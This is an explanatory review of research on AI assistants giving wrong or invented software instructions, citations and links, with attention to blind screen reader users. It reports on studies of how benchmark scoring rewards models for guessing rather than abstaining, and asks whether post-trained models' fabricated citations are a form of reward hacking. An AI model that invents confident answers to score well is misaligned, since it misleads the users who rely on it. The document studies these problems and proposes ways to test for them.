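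Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. They choose a confidence threshold, *t*, and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A right answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" still scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which is a slip; the 2026 version has 3.)

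| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a 3-point penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses real conversations and a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with errors or hallucinations, so a reply with an invented menu path could still score higher than one that admits to not knowing.

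The scoring can also change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it usually abstained. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right.

In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated the scoring, a double check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

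This is good evidence that ordinary scoring discourages a useful fix, but it doesn't show that scoring taught the models to guess. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to compare open models before and after post-training. With no special instructions, an estimated 9.0% of the pretrained models' answers contained a citation that was fabricated or didn't support the claim, compared with 34.2% after post-training. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the figures were 0.8% and 73.7%. The pretrained models seldom cited anything, so their low rates don't show that their citations were more accurate.

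Post-training clearly made a difference in these models, but Naboulsi's answer on whether rewards were to blame is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions may supply two citations simply because the user asked for two. Asking for an exact menu path could have a similar effect, since it also calls for a specific detail that the model may not have. Blind users can't easily avoid the risk by asking for less detail, because vague steps are no use to them.

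### Would different grading be enough?

Leading models now hallucinate less, although the main benchmarks haven't changed. *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asks why this would happen as models' benchmark scores rise if chasing those scores is the problem. The blogger also tried the 2025 paper's question about Kalai's birthday on several models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they didn't know, while DeepSeek's model invented an answer three times.

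In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially, but say that accuracy scores still hold back further progress. That weaker claim is easier to defend. Developers can resist the incentive to favor models that guess, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its SimpleQA score.

The LessWrong post raises the more serious difficulty that people and automated graders can mistake a plausible falsehood for a right answer, and a penalty does nothing about errors the grader misses. Naboulsi trained an automated judge only on superficial features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed, and the judge preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time. To grade a how-to answer properly, someone would have to try the steps in the right version of the program with the right screen reader.

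*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that the people who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer answers that agree with them. New benchmark rules wouldn't change that preference, which could also discourage a model from telling users that a feature doesn't exist.

Abstaining also has a downside for users. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects that the proposal would harm the user experience. How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct menu path saves someone five minutes. If a wrong one wastes 15 seconds of a sighted user's time, a guess is worthwhile if it has more than about a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong one wastes ten minutes of a blind user's time, the chance needs to be above 67%. The assistant should therefore guess less often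 for the blind user.

Stating the penalty in a prompt doesn't make models adjust their caution very well. When Kalai and colleagues announced penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double check, which is worse than if they had abstained every time.

Training can help. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), new rewards brought a model's stated confidence closer to its real accuracy on difficult mathematics problems. But a fixed penalty teaches only one level of caution, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). An earlier attempt to teach a model to follow different thresholds failed to produce distinct behaviour, which the 2026 method is meant to fix.

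There is also a theoretical objection, a proof by Xu and colleagues (cited in *The System Hallucination Scale*) that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of limited use as an assistant. Better grading can lead a model to say "I don't know" when it hasn't learned an NVDA command, but the user still needs the command.

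### What search repairs and what it leaves

Web search and document retrieval can give the model pages to answer from, which is a form of grounding. If an assistant finds the current NVDA guide, it no longer has to rely on what it learned about a rare command or an old version.

Sometimes no suitable page exists, because documentation usually describes what a program has and seldom what it lacks. A search for a removed setting may therefore find only old tutorials. Chen and colleagues attributed AskEase's invented Chrome menu paths to a gap of this kind. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search doesn't produce a confident answer.

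The search can also return the wrong page. Naboulsi cites a study in which commercial legal research tools fabricated material in 17% to 33% of cases, even though they consult a database before answering. With software, a genuine page may still not fit the user's question. Someone who asks how to add a motion path in PowerPoint for the web could get Microsoft's instructions for the desktop program. The assistant might copy them perfectly, and anyone checking the answer against the source would find no error. Likewise, Microsoft's general article on Word tables would give a blind user accurate steps that rely on a mouse.

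A model might retrieve the right page and still neglect a line in it about versions or keyboard use. This is an inference from Hu and colleagues' experiments, in which models sometimes failed to act on a condition in the question itself. The researchers had switched off web search, so the experiments did not show how models handle pages they retrieve.

Retrieval seems to work best together with training that rewards models for abstaining when they should. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines the two. Removing either the penalty for misplaced confidence or the reward for abstaining made its answers to general knowledge questions less precise and less truthful on average.

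Users often leave out which version of the software they have, even when the answer depends on it. An assistant that reads the screen may be able to find out, but any other has to ask. Under the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, asking "Which version of PowerPoint are you using?" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

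## How often answers to software questions are wrong

Published error rates for AI help with software range from 2% to 86%, mostly because the studies counted different things. The low figure is the share of AI-written code samples that named a nonexistent software package. The high figure is the share of answers about digital abuse in which experts found any fault, including a missing warning.

No study seems to have measured how often current assistants give screen reader users wrong instructions, so any estimate has to come from studies of related tasks.

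### What the percentage is a percentage of

Suppose a tester checks 100 answers of eight steps each and finds 40 wrong steps, which is 5% of the 800 steps. If each wrong step is in a different answer, 40% of the answers contain an error. The rate per answer is closer to what a user experiences, because one wrong step can stop the whole task.

To get from one rate to the other, people often assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in the next no more or less likely. If each step is right 95% of the time, the chance that all eight are right is then

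0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

About one answer in three would contain at least one wrong step. Longer answers do worse.

| Chance that each step is right | All 3 steps right | All 8 steps right | All 15 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 43% | 21% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 46% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 86% |

For 95% of eight-step answers to be fully right, each step would have to be right about 99.4% of the time.

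Real errors probably aren't independent. An assistant that gives a Windows user Mac instructions will get several steps wrong at once, which leaves fewer errors for the other answers. If 5% of steps are wrong, the share of answers with no wrong steps can be anywhere from 60%, if no answer has more than one wrong step, to 95%, if all the wrong steps are in the same 5% of answers.

The position of the error matters too. If the first menu doesn't exist, the user can't reach the seven correct steps that follow. If only the last step is wrong, the user may already be in the right dialog and able to find the setting by listening to a few more controls. Both answers count as wrong in a rate per answer, and both have one wrong step out of eight in a rate per step, so neither rate shows this difference.

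Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Some count only things that don't exist, while others include omissions, poor explanations or advice that is correct but dangerous. An answer with no fabricated steps can still have all of these other faults.

### Coding tools for blind programmers

*LLM impact on BLV programming* (Chandrasekar, Couvillion and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to this subject, tested AI tools on tasks from earlier research on blind and low-vision programmers. The tools were ChatGPT and the assistants in the code editors Visual Studio Code, Google Colab, PyCharm and Neovim. The researchers counted the tasks each tool supported, then judged how many of those it got wrong.

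| Type of task | VS Code | Google Colab | PyCharm | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding code (9 tasks) | 1 of 8 wrong | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Debugging (13) | 1 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| Editing (7) | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Navigation (18) | 1 of 13 | 2 of 14 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Total (47) | 4 of 41 | 2 of 43 | 6 of 41 | 3 of 44 |

The totals are sums of the paper's figures. Neovim is missing because its figures contradict each other. The paper lists it as supporting one of the seven editing tasks, then reports one error in six.

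ChatGPT was wrong on 7% of the tasks it supported. It did not support three of the 47 tasks, so it failed to give correct help with 13% of the full set. For navigation tasks alone, the rates were 20% and 33%. The higher figure matters more to someone who needs an answer, because an unsupported task also leaves them without help.

The four tools failed most often at navigation, getting 16% of supported navigation tasks wrong, compared with 5% of all the others. Navigation tasks resemble how-to questions because they involve finding something. In one task, the user wanted to know where three of a program's 20 variables changed. ChatGPT got all three wrong, and PyCharm's assistant got one wrong. When asked to find a method (a named piece of code), Colab and ChatGPT explained how to find it instead of giving its location.

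The paper's counts cover whole tasks and don't separate keyboard shortcuts from other answers, so they can't show which tool is most likely to invent a shortcut. They are also too small to rank the tools, since the difference between Colab's two errors and PyCharm's six could easily be chance. The number of tasks is uncertain too, because the paper mentions 31 scenarios in one place but the groups in its table add up to 47.

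Chandrasekar and colleagues also watched five blind or low-vision programmers work on two Python programs that contained deliberate errors. ChatGPT misled only one of the five, and only once, but the effect on that participant's work was serious. ChatGPT suggested that a comment (a note explaining the code) was in the wrong place, when the comment was correct and the code beside it was wrong. The participant deleted the comment and then pursued the wrong problem.

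### Advice on technology-facilitated abuse

People who fear that a partner or stalker is watching them through their phone ask about passwords, location sharing, spyware and account settings. These questions are more like everyday device support than programming questions are, and researchers have checked the answers in unusual detail because mistakes can be dangerous.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, evaluated 268 answers to questions from published research, Reddit and Quora. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) gave 139 of the answers, and Claude 3.7 (February 2025 version) and two chatbots for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee, gave 43 each. Experts compared each answer with an average of about three authoritative sources.

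Raters judged 86% of the answers imperfect, meaning incomplete, unsafe or not fully accurate. (The paper's introduction gives 81%.) The share with some inaccuracy ranged from 44% for GPT-4o to 62% for Ruth, and the share rated unsafe from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

Many of these faults were unsuitable or missing advice rather than invented steps. In 21 cases, a chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware, account hijacking or harassment. The instructions for installing a VPN may be correct, but it doesn't solve those problems. The most common safety fault, which the experts recorded 88 times, was leaving out advice to collect evidence without alerting the abuser. The 86% rate of imperfect answers therefore doesn't measure how often an answer would send someone to the wrong menu.

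To check that their accuracy ratings agreed, two researchers independently rated the same 30 answers, and both rated all 30 as completely accurate. This couldn't show whether they would agree about an inaccurate answer. They later found accuracy faults in at least 44% of each chatbot's answers, and at that rate 30 accurate answers in a row would be extremely unlikely. The researchers may have become stricter, or the trial answers may have been easier. A colleague reviewed each later set of ratings, which makes careless mistakes less likely but is weaker than a second independent rating.

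*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. In September 2025, the researchers put 50 questions from a Reddit forum on stalking to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and another support chatbot, HopeChat. They used the free web versions and started a new session for each question. Two people compared the 250 answers with reference answers based on official documentation and digital safety guides.

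Tabassum and colleagues found damaging guidance in 49 of the 250 answers (19.6%). They defined this as advice that could increase danger or destroy evidence, such as resetting a phone without first considering how the abuser might react. The two studies counted different things, so the fall from 86% to 20% isn't evidence of progress. The 86% includes answers with harmless omissions, which the 20% leaves out. Tabassum and colleagues also found that complete technical guidance was uncommon.

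The study also applied the same test to web pages and Reddit threads. Damaging guidance appeared in 17.3% of the 236 relevant pages from Google searches and in 13.3% of the 30 relevant Reddit threads, which is only four threads. AI advice was therefore not clearly more dangerous than what people would have found elsewhere.

The comparison isn't quite equal because the researchers excluded irrelevant pages and threads but included every chatbot answer. Forums may give bad advice slightly less often but still leave more people without an answer. In the larger set of Reddit questions, only 52% of those with any replies had a thread that addressed the question, while four of the five chatbots gave relevant answers to between 88% and 96% of the questions.

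### Repair questions and the wrong problem

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 991 Reddit questions about broken phones, broken computers and lost data. Experienced technicians wrote the reference solutions. GPT-5.4 did best, with a combined score of 0.84 out of 1 for data recovery in English.

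That score combines ratings for correctness, completeness, practicality and safety, so it doesn't mean that 84% of the answers were right. An answer can gain points for being thorough and lose them for being hard to follow. GPT-5.4 mini, another model from the winner's developer, assigned the ratings and may have favoured a similar style of answer.

Most of the questions concerned hardware. Of the 306 about computers, the researchers classified only 17 as operating system or software problems. The results are therefore weak evidence about menu paths, but some of the faults would matter to a screen reader user. When GPT-5.4 scored badly on computer repair, it often gave long lists of commands without putting the most likely fix first. A screen reader user may have to try several unnecessary commands before hearing the useful one.

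On phone repair, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 all scored below 0.25 out of 1 for safety. They often left out warnings about batteries and other hazards. The researchers had asked every model for concise answers, which may have contributed to these omissions, so the models might do better if allowed to give longer answers.

An answer can also contain correct steps for the wrong problem. *XYBench* (2026) tests models on questions in which the person asking has misunderstood something, including some from the programming site Stack Overflow. For example, someone might ask how to reinstall a program when the real problem is a muted sound device. On three sets of questions, models trailed human answers by 25 to 40 percentage points at identifying the misconception.

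Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded those answers. In a sample of 500 that the researchers checked, its grades matched those of human graders at least 74% of the time on each measure, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The gap is still large enough to raise doubts about tests that only check whether the steps exist, because an assistant could pass such a test by giving accurate instructions for reinstalling the program.

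### Programming answers and invented packages

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. This is the best-known early error rate, and people still quote it as if it described current assistants, although the model tested is long obsolete.

A newer study, *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026), found hallucinations in 58.3% of answers, averaged over 20 models. Comparing this with the earlier percentage can't establish whether models have improved, because the newer study's questions were harder. They were about how code behaved at a specific place in a real project, while Stack Overflow questions are often about a programming language in general. *RubberDuckBench* also had only 15 questions, and its average includes weaker models as well as leading ones.

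*RubberDuckBench* is more useful as an example of how models can score well with few fully correct answers. People spent an average of 12 hours writing a detailed marking scheme for each question, and models got partial credit. The best model, Grok 4, earned 69% of the available points. Yet even the best models answered at most two of the 15 questions completely correctly in every trial. A how-to answer that earned 69% might look quite good to an examiner and still fail at one essential step.

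Invented software packages give a clearer comparison over time. A package is ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. Testers can look up the name, so an invented package is much easier to identify than an invented menu item. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) tested models available in 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for models that anyone could download.

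*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading 2026 models on 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. In the November version of the paper, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the models' package mentions referred to packages that do not exist. Downloadable models have caught up with commercial ones on this measure, but leading models still invent packages about as often as commercial models did in 2024. Models became much better at programming in those two years, so this kind of fabrication does not necessarily disappear as general ability improves.

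The same paper gives a rate per piece of code of between 2.2% and 3.4%. This is lower than its rate per item, although a rate per answer is usually higher because an answer contains several items. The rate is probably lower here because some pieces of code name no package and others contain more than one invented name.

An earlier version of the paper listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but when the researchers checked the live registries, they found that 26 were correct. The name that a programmer writes in code can differ from the name in the registry. For example, programmers write "PIL" to use the Python image package Pillow. Researchers made the same kind of mistake when they reported PowerPoint's Zigzag option as invented, although some versions have it. Testers of menu paths have no single registry to check against, so they should expect more such mistakes.

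An invented package can also do more harm than a button that doesn't exist, because an attacker can register the package's name and wait for someone to download it. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and at least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malicious software in the past.

### How often models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to mistake for an error rate. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that allows a model to abstain. The rate is the share of questions on which the model guessed rather than abstained, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly.

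The figures below come from two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). "Effort" is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Month | Guessed when it did not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
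| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not of all the questions. Working out the share of all answers that are wrong also requires knowing how many questions the model answered correctly. Suppose one model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the other five, giving three wrong answers. A second model answers 60 correctly, guesses on 10% of the other 40, giving four wrong answers, and abstains on the remaining 36. The second model is wrong slightly more often even though it guesses far less readily.

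Which model is better depends on the questions. For common tasks in Word, the first model would give more help with little downside. But if someone asks only about obscure commands that neither model has learned, the first model invents an answer 60 times out of 100 and the second 10 times. Screen reader questions may be more like these obscure ones, which makes the guessing rate important to blind users, but nobody has measured it on questions about JAWS or NVDA.

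Current models differ very widely in how often they guess, which shows that a capable model doesn't have to guess frequently. However, a model that rarely guesses on factual questions may still guess often on how-to questions. It can decline to give a date in one sentence, but instructions might take eight steps. If the model has reliable information for only seven, a guess at the eighth is harder to notice.

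### A test for screen reader instructions

The existing studies of blind users don't establish how often AI answers to software questions are wrong. Kodandaram and colleagues collected reports of wrong instructions but did not report how often they occurred. Chen and colleagues measured how often the first answer worked, but only for their own assistant, AskEase. Khurana and colleagues scored answers about PowerPoint and Excel, but the answers came from GPT-4, which is out of date.

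A useful test would start with real questions from blind people, covering several programs and the main screen readers. Some should ask about features that no longer exist, because such questions are one of the most likely causes of fabrication. The testers should use the ordinary versions of the assistants, start a new chat each time, and ask each question more than once, since the same model can answer well one day and badly the next. They should record the date, the model and whether web search and memory were on.

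Researchers should also ask each question in two forms, once as the person originally wrote it and once with the device, program, version and screen reader added. Real questions often lack these details. *Helping the Helper* (2026) collected 57 technology questions from older adults and found that 24 lacked critical context, most often the device, operating system or app. GPT-4o then asked follow-up questions and tried to rewrite 48 of the questions in a clear and complete form, which it did correctly for 68.8% of them. That figure measures understanding of the question, so an assistant can go wrong before it gives any steps. Comparing the two forms would show how many errors come from missing details and how many remain when the assistant has those details.

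Next, an experienced screen reader user would follow each answer exactly, with the display off, on a computer set up to match the question. If a control seemed to be missing, a sighted colleague would look for it on the screen, in case it was there without a label. If the colleague couldn't find it either, the testers would check other versions of the program before calling the step invented.

Software could do part of this work. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a checker for shell commands, which are instructions that people type instead of choosing from menus. It looks for the program on the computer and reads the program's help text to see which options exist. In a test on 9,930 commands, of which 1,986 were valid, it caught every command that named a missing program and about 92% of those with an invented option. But it also rejected 198 valid commands, about one in ten, because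 it didn't find their options in the help text.

Those figures describe the checker and don't show how often AI assistants produce bad commands. There seems to be no 2026 error rate for command-line answers either. But a similar program could reduce the manual work by comparing a keystroke with NVDA's published list of commands or searching an application's menus for a name. A person would still have to judge whether the command worked as described and whether the screen reader announced the result.

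If about 10% of answers are wrong, testers would need roughly 385 independent answers from each assistant to estimate the error rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. If each answer has eight steps, they would have to try more than 3,000 steps per assistant. Answers about the same program are likely to share mistakes, so the testers would need still more answers or a wider range of programs.

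For each assistant, the testers should publish the share of steps that were wrong, the share of answers that contained a wrong step, and the share of questions it declined to answer. Separate counts for fabricated, misapplied and inaccessible steps would show what to fix. The testers should also apply the same procedure to past human replies from JAWS and NVDA mailing lists. Only a comparison on the same questions would show whether an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time is better or worse than the help blind users already have.

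## Invented and dead links

AI answers to software questions often include a link to a tutorial or help page, and some of these links don't work. The people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed lost time looking for guides that didn't exist. Links are easier to test than menu paths because a program can try thousands of web addresses and record which ones work, so researchers have better figures for invented links than for invented steps.

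### Four kinds of link

| Kind of link | Definition | What the user finds |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting link | It works, and the page backs up the answer | The same instructions, or more detail |
| Unsupporting link | It works, but the page doesn't back up the answer | A real page, often on the right topic, without the step in question |
| Stale link | It once worked and no longer does | An error message or the site's home page |
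| Fabricated link | The model made up the address, and it never existed | An error message or the site's home page |

Stale and fabricated links look alike because a website usually returns the same code, 404 ("not found"), whether the owner deleted the page or never had one. The difference matters to the user because the tutorial behind a stale link was real and may have moved or survive as a copy elsewhere. Searching for a tutorial that the model made up wastes time, unless a similar one exists.

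Researchers distinguish invented links from dead ones by checking the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has been saving copies of web pages since the 1990s. If the archive has a copy of the page at a broken address, the page once existed. Otherwise, the researchers infer that the model made the address up.

That inference can be wrong in either direction. The archive is missing many real pages, so a deleted page can look fabricated. A fabricated link can look like a working one, because some sites redirect unknown addresses to the home page instead of showing an error.

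### How often models make up links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) applied this method to answers from ten AI systems. The tasks came from DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English on subjects such as finance, science and technology. Eight of the systems were search-augmented models, which search the web and write an answer. The other two were research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report.

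A program tried every address and counted it as broken if the site didn't respond or returned any error code except 403, which usually means the site is blocking automated visitors. It then looked for each broken address in the Wayback Machine and classed it as fabricated if the archive had no copy.

| System | Links | Broken | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
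| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Google's research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

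The links in the table add up to 23,269, but the paper gives a total of 53,090 for DRBench. The larger figure presumably includes links from systems that the researchers left out of the comparison.

None of the four GPT models had stale links, and the archive had no record of any of their broken links. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models may have been writing addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results. The numbers are small, though, since GPT-4.1 had only about 18 broken links.

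The researchers describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, but they acknowledge that a real page missing from the archive would count as fabricated, which pushes the rates up, so it is safer to treat them as approximate. Some of the stale links may have worked when the models supplied them, because the researchers tested answers that others had collected earlier. Newer models have since replaced all ten systems, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

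### Why the two research agents differed

Taken together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. The shares of broken links were 16.2% for the agents and 6.8% for the search-augmented models.

Google's research agent invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which is below the average for the search-augmented models. Google's agent also supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so their combined rate mostly reflects its results. The study is good evidence that one research agent often invented links, but it doesn't show that research agents in general do so more than other systems.

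Google's agent gave about 113 links per task, so a typical report would have contained around 15 fabricated ones. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, of which one or two were fabricated. It still gave many broken links, but about 65% of them were stale.

Rao and colleagues suggest that when an agent combines material from many pages, it may also combine parts of their addresses into one that looks right but doesn't exist. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has opened. The researchers could not verify either explanation because they had no access to the agents' internal workings.

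### Having the model test its own links

A broken link is one of the few errors that a model can detect with a simple tool. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth that classifies addresses as live, dead but archived, probably fabricated, or unknown. They gave it to three models and had them answer 435 questions. The models could test their links, replace the ones that failed and test again.

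According to the researchers' main figures, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a table in the same paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably fabricated and another 0.6% as dead but archived, for a total of 2.4%, which is still far below 16.0%. The table may include links that the model suggested and later dropped.

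The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. The researchers used a real browser to open 600 such links from an earlier test, and 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclassified links would add one or two percentage points to each model's share of dead links.

The method also depends on the model acting on the results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, tested its links but kept suggesting ones that the program had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. More importantly, the experiment measured only whether links worked. A model could pass by replacing a fabricated tutorial with any live page, even one that didn't support the answer.

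### Do these results apply to software tutorials?

Research tasks differ from questions such as "How do I add page numbers in Word?" The closest figure for such questions comes from the second part of the study, which used ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Across three models, 6.1% of the links for engineering and technology questions were broken, compared with 8.2% for all fields. The rate was highest for theology (11.4%) and lowest for business (5.4%).

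That 6.1% is probably a poor measure of invented tutorials, because the researchers took the links for this part of the study from the sources each model's search tool returned, not from the text of the answers. A search tool can return a page that has since disappeared, but it is unlikely to return an invented one. The field rates also don't separate stale links from fabricated ones.

An assistant may not search the web before answering a how-to question. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3 searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. In chats that users donated to the researchers, ChatGPT searched in only about 6% of its replies, though the share has been rising.

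A model that doesn't search the web has to produce links from memory. Rao and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues on medical questions, in which models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time. Tutorial addresses may be at least as hard to reproduce. A YouTube video's address, for example, contains an 11-character string that a model can't work out from the title.

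Tutorials also disappear, as other web pages do. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center estimate that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are gone. Software companies have another reason to move or remove help pages, because their products keep changing.

How-to answers written without a search could therefore have a higher share of fabricated links than the 3% to 13% in the DRBench results, but a current assistant that searches and copies addresses directly from the search results could fabricate far fewer. Neither study tested links to software tutorials separately, so the rate for those links is unknown.

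### What a dead link costs a screen reader user

Suppose an answer about tables in Word ends with a link called "Complete JAWS guide to Word tables". A screen reader announces the name and the word "link", but the user can't tell from these whether the page exists. NVDA has a command that speaks a link's address, but a fabricated address can sound as reasonable as a real one.

If a dead link opens a page titled "Page not found", the screen reader will probably read the title first and the user will know within seconds. But some sites open their home page instead, or put the error message below the menus and a cookie notice. A sighted user would probably notice a large "404" in the middle of the screen, while a screen reader user may hear the company's name and a list of products, and have to go through the headings to find out whether the linked guide is further down.

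Even after a clear error message, the user can't tell whether the guide has moved or never existed, so the natural response is to search for its title. At the 106 seconds per page of results that Kodandaram and colleagues cite, two searches would take about three and a half minutes. If the model made up the guide, that time is wasted. The user may also have to open and listen to real guides with similar names before ruling them out.

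Then the user has to get back to the answer. The browser's Back command should return to the chat if the link opened in the same tab. Otherwise, the user has to close the new tab. The screen reader may resume at the link or at the top of the conversation. If it resumes at the top, the user has to find the right reply and then the right step. This is harder when replies have no headings, which was Ozer's complaint about ChatGPT in Safari.

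All of this can happen even if every instruction in the answer is correct. The failed link may also make the user doubt the steps, although a model can give correct steps from memory and still get a tutorial's address wrong.

### Why a working link proves little

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested links in research reports by 14 models. For each claim with a link, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the claim. An AI model judged topic and support, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate the test of support.

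For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 76.8%. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the pages supported only 47.7% of its claims.

The test may have been too strict, because the researchers applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own. Some of those sentences may have been the model's own comments rather than claims attributed to the page. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but clearly far more links worked than supported the claims attached to them.

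More searching made this worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of times a model could use its tools from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links remained just as likely to work and to be on topic, so a user who opened only a few would not have noticed the decline.

A how-to answer may link to Microsoft's real page about tables even though the shortcut in step three appears nowhere on that page. Opening the page and hearing the right title won't reveal this, so a blind user has to search the page for the shortcut or listen to the relevant part.

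### Links raise trust before anyone opens them

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

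Ding and colleagues gave some participants random citations taken from other people's questions. They report that even these increased trust, but their analysis supports this only weakly. The estimated gain was about 0.39 points for relevant citations and 0.13 for random ones, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could move the mouse over it to see its address. They did this for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. They gave those answers lower ratings, perhaps because they were already suspicious. Most screen reader users have no direct equivalent to hovering with a mouse, so the percentage may not apply to them.

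A larger experiment, reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found a smaller effect. The researchers showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one made no measurable difference to trust.

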